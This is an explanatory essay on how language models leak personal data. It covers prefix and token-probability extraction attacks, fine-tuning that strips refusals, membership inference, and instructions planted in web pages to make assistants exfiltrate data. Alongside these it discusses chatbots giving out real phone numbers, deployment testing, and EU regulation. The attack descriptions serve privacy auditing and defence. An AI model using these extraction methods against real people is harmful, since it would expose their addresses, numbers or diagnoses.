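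Models that were better at using what they had learned revealed more in conversation, even when they were smaller, but models that were better at reciting the biographies did not necessarily reveal more. Some kinds of detail were also easier to extract than others.

Suppose one model produces the address "heronlake52" only after the exact sentence on the choir's page. A prefix attack will extract the address, but the model may fail to give it when asked "How do I contact the choir's treasurer?" Another model may have lost the page's wording but still give the address a high probability after many different questions about the choir. The first model would look riskier under a prefix attack, but ordinary users would get the address from the second.

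Memorization is still relevant to leakage through chat. The second model can't have guessed "heronlake52", so it must have retained the address from training in some form. The study is a reason to question the habit of measuring memorization only by recitation. A tester with access to token probabilities can also measure the address's probability after ordinary questions and compare it with the probabilities of matched controls after the same questions.

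The study's main finding is that the two kinds of leakage don't always rise together. It used fine-tuning data about invented people, so it doesn't establish how often the two diverge in commercial models, which learn most of their facts in pre-training.

Wei and colleagues inserted chats, alongside biographies, into their models' training data because, in their early experiments, even small models trained on chat histories indirectly leaked the personas of the people chatting. A search for copied sentences may miss such a leak.

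### Phone numbers from commercial chatbots

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. Her article covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). A Gizmodo reporter followed up on the story and got his own outdated address and phone number from ChatGPT (*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, 2026).

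For *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, Pérez Colomé (2026) interviewed Fernando, a Spanish engineer whose case came to light in November. Between August and October, he received at least eight calls or messages from people trying to reach businesses. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy and sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. Others wanted a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes or a car wash. Where Fernando could find out which chatbot had given out his number, it was usually Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given it to a Russian cook looking for work.

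A model can invent the same number repeatedly if it assigns that number a slightly higher probability than the rest. The repetition that made Fernando doubt that the chatbots were making the number up is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The number might also appear on a web page that the chatbots' search tools retrieve, or in the training data as an example in a website template. Memorizing the number as Fernando's would not alone explain why a model gave it for so many unrelated businesses.

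Whatever the cause, the usual tests would probably have missed it. Behavioural privacy tests reward refusals, but a chatbot should help someone who wants a business's number. A prefix attack would need a training document containing Fernando's number, and there may not be one. People who contacted Fernando also revealed their own private information. One woman, thinking she was writing to a clinic, sent Fernando her name, her photograph and a question about treating menopause symptoms.

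### What models associate with a name

News reports can't show how common such leaks are, because they cover only the cases that someone noticed. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) systematically tested eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok-3, on 50 personal attributes of 100 famous people. As a control, they used 100 invented names that matched no real person.

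Each model had to complete the last word of unfinished statements, such as one saying that a certain person lives in "Ho". This was repeated with different wordings and opening letters. If the answers kept converging on one value, the model's confidence was recorded as high.

Confidence was higher for famous people than for invented ones, so the models' answers depended on information about real people. But confident answers were often wrong. For the websites where a person has an account, average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2% of answers were right. Many models also completed phone numbers with "+1", the country code for the United States and Canada. Someone who sees a chatbot give the same answer five times could easily mistake a default like this for a memorized fact.

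Staufer and Morehouse then let 303 residents of the European Union check what GPT-4o associated with their own names. The model was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of the 50 attributes, including gender, hair colour, languages and sexual orientation. Most of these are easy to guess. A first name usually indicates gender, a full name often suggests a language, and answering "heterosexual" for everybody would be right well over 60% of the time.

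The researchers argue that guessing from overall frequencies can't explain all of this, since GPT-4o correctly gave some people blue eyes although brown is the most common colour worldwide. However, blue eyes are much more common in Europe, and some of the unfinished statements included a hint, the first two letters of the true answer the participant had entered. The random letter pairs used for comparison all contained a vowel, so "bl" could appear only if it began a true answer. Comparing the answers with those for an unnamed person should have removed some of the hint's effect, but the hint may still have raised the scores.

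The study is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o can infer likely traits than that it has memorized facts about ordinary people. Inference can still be a privacy problem. A chatbot that tells an employer a named applicant's sexual orientation may do harm whether it memorized the information, guessed correctly or guessed wrong. An extraction attack can't measure this harm, since there may be no training text to extract.

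People may worry most about other data. In a separate survey by Staufer and Morehouse, 155 EU residents were most concerned about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions, and much less concerned about hair or eye colour.

### Where did the chatbot get the address?

Suppose a chatbot gives Tamworth's address to someone who asked about choir fees. The reply looks the same whether the model memorized the address, found it by searching the web, worked it out, or copied it from its context (all the text it receives along with the question). A tester can often tell which happened by changing the conditions.

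| Source of the address | A useful check | Would an extraction attack on the weights find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized training text | The model still gives it with no search, files or stored memories, and prefers it to matched controls | Yes, with a suitable prompt and enough attempts |
| Live web search | It disappears when search is off | No |
| Inference | The model does equally well on similar addresses it never saw | No, though a careless tester may count it as extracted |
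| Files or stored memories | It disappears in a new account with no files | No |

A change of address can also help distinguish memorization from search. If Tamworth's address changes after the model's training ends and the chatbot gives the new one, the model can't have memorized it. If the chatbot gives the old address after the choir has removed it, memorization is more likely, but a search tool could still have found it in an outdated directory. The Gizmodo reporter's outdated details are ambiguous for the same reason.

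Web search is especially effective at finding rare data. Luo and colleagues' low success rates suggest that a model is unlikely to memorize an address that appears on only one page, but a search engine can find it there. A model trained on data with every email address removed could pass every extraction test, and a chatbot built on it could still find Tamworth's address by searching the web.

Leaks from the context don't depend on memorization either. If the choir connects a chatbot to its membership files, a visitor to its website may be able to get a member's home address from the chatbot. The model only needs to copy text from its context, as in Cooper and colleagues' repetition experiment.

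Some of that context comes from earlier conversations. *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) describes research on how ChatGPT retains information from past chats and uses it to build a detailed profile of each user. Many services let people view and delete these memories, but Staufer and Morehouse point out that such settings control only what the application stores, not what the model learned in training. A user who deletes every memory may still find that the model has memorized their address. Attacks on the model's weights won't reveal the profile, because the application stores it separately.

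Personal data can also leak without appearing in a reply. Genbeta's *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (2026) reports that a Spanish team found several AI assistants passing data from people's chats to advertisers. Neither a refusal test nor an extraction attack would detect this, because the data never passes through the model's output.

### Does memorization get too much attention?

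In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that privacy research focuses too heavily on memorized training data. They sort privacy incidents into five types, only one of which is a model reproducing its training data. Another type covers chats that are exposed because users didn't understand what they had agreed to, or because someone compromised the provider.

The evidence from products gives them considerable support. Three of the four sources in the table don't require memorization, and each phone-number case described here can plausibly be explained without it. For someone like Tamworth, whose address is on one public page, live search is probably a much greater risk than memorization.

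But counting the types of incident doesn't show how often each one happens or how much harm it does. Nobody has taken a representative sample of the personal data that chatbots reveal and traced each item to its source. Until someone does, claims that memorization causes only a small share of the harm will rest mainly on plausibility.

The remedies also differ. The choir can take its page down, a user can delete a stored memory, and a company can restrict which files its chatbot reads. None of these steps removes data memorized in a model's weights, and people who have already downloaded an open model will keep that data. Memorization could therefore deserve more attention than its share of incidents suggests.

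Mireshghallah (2025) argues more narrowly in a set of slides that verbatim memorization of pre-training data is not a big problem, and that the real risk is fine-tuning data, which a model typically sees about ten times instead of once. Al Sahili and colleagues' extraction of phone numbers from fine-tuned models fits this well. But in Mireshghallah's later experiment with Zhang, DeepSeek-V3.1 could give some hard-to-guess Enron addresses before the researchers trained it further, which is evidence against dismissing the risk from pre-training.

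Data from a conversation can also become training data. Mireshghallah and Li include users' conversations among the training data that a model might reproduce. If a choir member pastes an email from Tamworth into a chatbot and asks for help with a reply, her address is at first only in that conversation's context. If the provider later trains a model on its users' chats, the address could end up in the weights, where an extraction attack might find it.

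## What does each kind of evidence imply for deployment?

If a model has memorized Ilse Tamworth's address, a company that offers the model only through a chat window can still keep most people from getting the address, but a company that publishes the weights can't. The same test result can therefore justify one kind of release and rule out another, depending on who could attack the model and what access they would have.

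| Deployment | Who could attack, and how | Most useful test | What a pass supports | First fixes after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chat product | Any user, through prompts | Ordinary requests, then extraction attacks on the whole product | Launch, with monitoring | Refusal training, output filters, request limits |
| API that allows fine-tuning | Any customer, who can also retrain the model | Extraction after harmless fine-tuning | Offering fine-tuning, with monitoring | Filters outside the model, limits on fine-tuning, cleaner training data |
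| Downloadable weights | Anyone, with full access | Token probabilities compared with matched controls | Release, as far as the tested data is concerned | Removing personal data and duplicates, differential privacy, not releasing |
| Model fine-tuned on private records | People who hold part of a record | Targeted extraction and membership inference | Use by people with the access tested | Removing names before training, differential privacy, restricted access |
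| Assistant with search and memory | Other users, and people who write pages it reads | Invented records planted in files and memories | Connecting the sources tested | Access controls, separate memories, limits on search |

### A closed chat product

A company deploying a language model needs to know how often the model discloses someone's data in ordinary conversations and how hard a determined attacker would have to work to get it.

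For ordinary conversations, testers can draw 1,000 prompts at random from real use and check the replies for personal data. Suppose they find no leaks. If the product leaks in a share r of its replies, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a model leaks nothing in response to 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is about 0.3%. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. In 10 million conversations of one prompt each, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 leaks. The 1,000 clean replies are compatible with that many leaks or with none. Lowering the bound to 100 leaks would take about 300,000 test prompts, all with clean replies.

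The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and that the testers notice every leak. If they ask about 100 people in ten wordings each, and the model's response depends mostly on the person, they have closer to 100 independent prompts than 1,000, and the bound is closer to 3%. If their judge misses one leak in five, the bound for 1,000 independent prompts rises from 0.3% to almost 0.4%.

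The bound doesn't limit what an attacker could get, because it applies to prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and attackers choose their own. Suppose only one ordinary prompt in a billion makes the chatbot give Tamworth's address. The test will almost certainly miss that prompt, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The company therefore needs a separate extraction test with a stated budget, and a clean result from that test covers only the attacks it tried.

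If ordinary requests produce leaks, refusal training and output filters are sensible fixes, because they work on the requests that most people send. If only an expensive attack succeeds, the decision to launch depends on what the attack recovers. A company could reasonably launch with request limits and monitoring if the attack recovers contact details still on public websites, but not if it recovers medical records. A model that passes both tests may still have memorized a lot, so the company shouldn't cite the results as a reason to publish the weights.

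### An API that allows fine-tuning

Customers who can fine-tune a model can train away its refusals, on purpose or by accident. Nasr and colleagues did this to GPT-4 for $30 using public documents, so a company can't rely on spotting malicious training examples to prevent it. The original model's refusal rate is a poor guide to what customers can extract after fine-tuning.

A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model should fine-tune copies on harmless text, as customers would, and then run targeted extraction attacks on them. It should try several kinds of text, since Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on novels made far more memorized material extractable than fine-tuning on machine-written stories did. If the API returns token probabilities, the developer should use them in the tests, because an attacker could.

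If fine-tuning attacks recover personal data, more refusal training won't help much, because the next customer can undo it by fine-tuning the model. A filter that the developer runs outside the model will still work after fine-tuning, although it can miss altered copies of the data. The developer could also restrict fine-tuning to customers it has vetted, or withhold the fine-tuning service until it has trained a model on cleaner data. If the attacks recover no personal data, that supports offering the service, but the developer should keep checking the outputs because customers will fine-tune on text that nobody has tested.

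Customers also have to test what they build, because the developer's published safety scores describe the model before they changed it.

### Downloadable weights

Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't limit their requests or take back their copies. Users can also undo the model's refusal training, and an output filter on the developer's servers doesn't apply to downloaded copies.

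For an open-weight release, the most useful test compares the token probabilities of training texts with those of matched controls, because it can detect memorized data that current attacks can't extract. Such data might matter little in a closed product, but a developer can't take back released weights when better attacks appear. Attackers can also use the data immediately. A harasser who has narrowed Tamworth's address down to ten possibilities could check which one the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would never produce the address in a reply.

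The developer should test the exact checkpoint it plans to release, along with fine-tuned and quantized copies. The tests should cover the texts most likely to cause trouble, such as heavily repeated pages and records with identity numbers. A pass then supports release for those kinds of data.

If a model fails, the reliable fixes are to remove personal data and duplicates and retrain, or to retrain with differential privacy. Unlearning is cheaper, but attackers have recovered supposedly deleted facts too often for unlearning alone to justify an irreversible release. If retraining costs too much, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through a chat product or a restricted API.

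### A model trained on private records

A hospital that trains a model on its patients' records has fewer potential attackers than a company that publishes a model, but those attackers may already have part of a record.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker must already know. They used EHRMamba2, a model built to predict the next entries in a hospital record and trained on a research collection with patients' identities removed. The records contain only standard codes for things like diagnoses, drugs and lab tests, with no free text.

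The researchers gave the model either a patient's age alone or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, leaving out codes directly related to the sensitive diagnosis they were looking for. They then generated many continuations of each record and flagged the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained that diagnosis.

| Sensitive diagnoses correctly flagged | Age only | 10 codes | 20 codes | 50 codes |
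|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0 | 6 | 8 | 23 |
| Substance abuse | 0 | 49 | 41 | 162 |
| Mental health | 0 | 8 | 11 | 202 |

Tonekaboni and colleagues call these numbers positive predictions, but their accuracy figures imply that the numbers include only correct predictions. With 50 codes, 41% of the flags for infectious disease, 58% for substance abuse and 72% for mental health were correct. Including the incorrect flags, the totals work out at 56, 281 and 280. The model found only 2% to 11% of the patients who had these conditions.

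A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model memorized a patient's record. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, as a doctor might from the same result. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and very little other information, which is harder to explain as medical reasoning.

The researchers changed a patient's age and kept the codes the same to separate memorization from inference. They treat a large change in the prediction as a sign that the model had memorized the individual. In the two cases they describe most fully, the model made similar predictions for similar ages, which suggests it was following a general pattern. But the test can mislead in both directions. A large change may only reflect how disease risk varies with age, and a model that recognizes a patient from a rare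 combination of codes might predict the same diagnosis at any age. Comparing the cases the test flags with those it flags among similar patients left out of training would give stronger evidence.

A membership inference attack on 10,000 records in the same study showed no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others.

These results are fairly reassuring for a tool that only the hospital's doctors can use, since someone who has 50 codes from a patient's record can probably open the rest of it. They are less reassuring for a public release. An insurer with part of a record might learn a diagnosis from the model, and the patient would be harmed whether the model had memorized or inferred it.

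Hospital letters and reports contain names, which create a different risk. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital's orthopaedics department. The models learned to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary, which was the only part that contained names.

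The attacker in this test already had some of the records with the names removed, and wanted to know whose they were. Each model was given the 50 tokens before a name, and the attack succeeded if greedy decoding produced the right name. Across seven models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, it succeeded 90 times before fine-tuning and 84 times afterwards. The models had never seen the private records before fine-tuning, so they must have guessed those first 90 names or copied them from the prompt.

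The results look worse if any name from anywhere in the records counts as a leak. By that measure, Llama 3.2 3B produced 558 different names before fine-tuning and 1,236 afterwards. Qwen3 1.7B went from 1,528 to 4,626, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1,002 to 310. Some of the increases may come from memorization, but fine-tuning also teaches a model where names appear in a discharge summary and which names are common in Munich. A hospital that counted only the names its fine-tuned model produced would badly overstate the leak. It needs to compare the count with that of the original model and, ideally, with that of a model fine-tuned on similar records from other patients.

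The targeted result doesn't show that the records are safe either. Szep and colleagues found that this attack gives only an approximate lower bound on what more sophisticated prompts can extract. When the prompt included the first letter of each name, Llama 3.2 1B gave 25 correct answers before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, although it produced only 15 different names each time.

Removing duplicates may help less here than in pre-training. For Llama 3.2 1B, the number of times a name appeared in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. The researchers suggest that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

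The researchers compared four ways to reduce leaks. On the discharge summaries, differential privacy reduced the number of names the model produced from anywhere in the records by more than 60%, the best result of the four, but training was unstable. Two methods applied after fine-tuning, an unlearning method and one that trained the model to prefer text with the names masked, gave more consistent results with less computing power. Both did considerably better than the other methods when the attacker could draw 32 samples per prompt.

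The choice of method depends on who will hold the model. If staff can reach it only through the hospital's own software, the less demanding methods may be enough. If other hospitals will receive the weights, differential privacy is safer, because further training could bring back names that a later correction had only suppressed. Even more simply, the hospital in this case could have removed the names before training, since a model doesn't need a patient's name to plan follow-up care.

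### An assistant with search and memory

An assistant that can search the web, read files and remember past conversations needs the same tests as any other chat product, plus tests of everything connected to it.

Testers can plant an invented address in one user's memories, or in a file that only some users may open, and then try to retrieve it using an account that shouldn't have access to it. Unlike tests for memorized training data, this test produces almost no false alarms, because a model is very unlikely to guess an address like "heronlake52". They should also plant instructions in a web page or email that the assistant will read, because an outsider could use such instructions to make it send private data elsewhere.

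If the model reveals the planted address, the company should make the software check each user's permissions before it passes any text to the model. Refusal training is a weaker fix, because the address is already in the model's context and one successful jailbreak could reveal it. Removing duplicates from the training data and using differential privacy wouldn't help. If the model doesn't reveal the address, that supports connecting the sources the testers tried, and the company should test again when it adds another.

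Public web pages are harder to deal with. Access controls can't stop an assistant from finding Tamworth's address on the choir's website, and a member with a question about fees should be able to find it. The company could instead limit searches that gather a private individual's details from several sites, and test whether the limit works.

### When the tests disagree

Suppose a chatbot refuses all of 1,000 direct requests for people's email addresses, but a prefix attack recovers 40 of 500 addresses from its training data and none of 500 matched controls. The refusals are good evidence that the chatbot is unlikely to reveal addresses to ordinary users who ask directly, and the attack is good evidence that the model has memorized addresses.

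The chatbot refused every request, but the attack recovered 8% of the addresses. Averaging the 100% refusal rate with the 92% of addresses withheld would give a privacy score of 96% and hide the 8%, which is the figure that matters to someone thinking of publishing the weights. The developer of a closed product might accept the same results if the attack is expensive and the addresses are still public, but should first find out whose addresses the attack recovered and what it cost per address.

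Even when extraction attacks find nothing, users may report that the chatbot is giving out a real person's phone number, as happened to the Spanish engineer Fernando. The company should block the number at once and then trace its source. If the number came from a web search, the company needs to fix the search tool, and retraining the model would waste money. If the model memorized the number, the extraction test missed it, perhaps because it used the wrong prompts. If the model made the number up, training it to say when it doesn't have a number would help more than cleaning the training data.

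### What a test report should state

Testers could write "We found no leakage of personal data" after typing ten questions into a chat window or after running a million prefix attacks with access to the weights. A useful report specifies the testers' access, budget and controls, the checkpoint, and whether they tested the bare model or the finished system with its filters.

In an invented example, testers had access to token probabilities for the release checkpoint of 3 November and switched its filters off. For each of 2,000 email addresses in the training data, they gave the model the 50 tokens before the address and drew 100 samples. The model produced 14 of the addresses, and none of 2,000 control addresses from newer pages.

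Each of these details affects what a reader can conclude. With one sample per address, the testers might have found three addresses instead of 14. Without controls, nobody could tell whether the model had guessed them. With the filters on, the result would apply to the filtered product, and a customer who planned to run the weights without filters would learn little from it. The report should also say how the testers chose the addresses, because the most repeated ones will give a higher rate than a random sample.

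### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so whether a trained model counts as anonymous matters greatly to anyone who develops or uses it. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, to address the question. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that authorities must decide case by case, and that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

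The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in the training data is "insignificant", a threshold it does not quantify. This applies both to extracting the data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, and to obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they need and the technology available.

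This standard is much stricter than requiring a low refusal failure rate. The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, but a test on 1,000 random prompts measures only an average. A model could pass such a test and still reveal the addresses of a few people whose details appear on hundreds of pages. Developers who claim that a model is anonymous should therefore focus their extraction attacks on data about the people at greatest risk.

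General chatbots are unlikely to meet the EDPB's standard for anonymity. A politician's date of birth is personal data, and most chatbots can give one from memory. The EDPB also says that a model can't be anonymous if its developer designed it to supply personal data from its training when asked about a specific person. A claim of anonymity is more realistic for a narrow model, such as one that predicts hospital codes.

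The European Data Protection Board accepts that refusals and output filters can make personal data harder to extract through queries, but notes that they may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. It allows authorities to expect less testing of an internal model that only employees can use than of a public one. It treats passing an attack test as evidence of resistance to that attack only.

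A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal, but its developer must comply with the GDPR, which includes having a legal basis for using the data, informing people and respecting their rights. A company that deploys someone else's model should also check that the developer didn't break the law by training on the personal data the model contains. The developer's test reports can help the company judge how much risk it is taking on.

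France's data protection authority, CNIL, turns the opinion into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Developers who train on personal data must analyse whether their model is anonymous, and in most cases this analysis must include attack tests. CNIL lists warning signs such as duplicated data, unusual individuals, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and fine-tuning on personal data. According to CNIL, a quick test shows memorization if it gets the model to reproduce training data, but recovering nothing doesn't rule memorization out.

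CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. Its example is a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on medical reports after replacing the patients' names with codes. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text used in pre-training, but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop there and treat the reports as being as easy to extract as the public text, or it can run harder attacks to find out how exposed they are. Stopping takes less work, but the hospital would then have to apply safeguards suited to leaked medical data when the only known leak is of public data.

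Under the guidance, the use of a closed system may fall outside the GDPR even if the underlying model isn't anonymous, provided nobody is reasonably likely to extract personal data through the system. Users, including malicious ones, must be unable to access or recover the model, and the company must always run attack tests on the system. Models with downloadable weights can't meet these conditions. Meeting them would also be difficult for an API that allows fine-tuning, because each customer can change how the model behaves.

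A model judged anonymous may not remain so as attacks improve, so CNIL tells developers to recheck that conclusion regularly. If someone extracts personal data, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and CNIL can require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. A developer that did a sufficient analysis, documented it and responded properly may not be at fault if an unforeseeable new attack succeeds later.

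### The PANAME audit library

Many companies lack the expertise to run these attacks. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project, starting that June, to build a software library for privacy tests. CNIL's partners are the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try the library, gave autumn 2026 as the planned publication date. Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026) reports that the partners released the first version on 7 December.

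About 30 companies tried the PANAME library before its release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. PANAME connects to a model, prepares the data, runs attacks, calculates the risk and writes a report. The attacks include membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data, with either black-box or white-box access. The library works with commercial-style APIs and a common file format for downloadable models, so it could be useful for several of the deployments discussed here.

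A shared tool should make results easier to compare, but it can't strengthen a weak attack. For example, a clean result from membership inference means little for typical pre-training text but more for a model fine-tuned on a small set of private records. CNIL asked the volunteers whether they could supply the reference models that some attacks need. According to Data Governance Signal, the partners warn that a clean audit doesn't rule out a leak.

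Testing can itself create a privacy problem, because a successful extraction attack leaves the tester with real people's details. CNIL told the volunteers to work in a secure environment, restrict access to the results, keep a record of what they did, and make no decisions about individuals based on what they found.

### Should the law look only at outputs?

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organization, argues that the law should focus on what a system discloses in its outputs. On this view, it matters whether a system reveals Tamworth's address to someone, not whether the address could in theory be recovered from the weights.

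There is a good case for judging closed products by their outputs. An address that no user can obtain does its owner little harm, and retraining a large model to remove it could be very expensive. Looking at outputs would also cover leaks from search tools and stored memories, which a regulator who examined only the weights could miss.

Disclosures are hard to observe. People usually won't know when a chatbot has given their address to a stranger, and a test that finds no leaks in 1,000 replies can't rule out tens of thousands of leaks once the model is widely used. A regulator who wants to prevent disclosures therefore has to use extraction tests to find out what an attacker could get.

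The two positions are also closer than they first appear. The EDPB asks whether people could realistically obtain personal data from a model, so a trace in the weights that nobody could recover or use wouldn't be enough to bring the model under the GDPR. For closed systems, CNIL comes even closer to ICLE's view by letting a company rely on what users can get out of the product.

The disagreement matters in practice when a model's weights are downloadable, because a regulator who waits for a disclosure can order the developer to stop distributing the model but can't recall the copies people already have.
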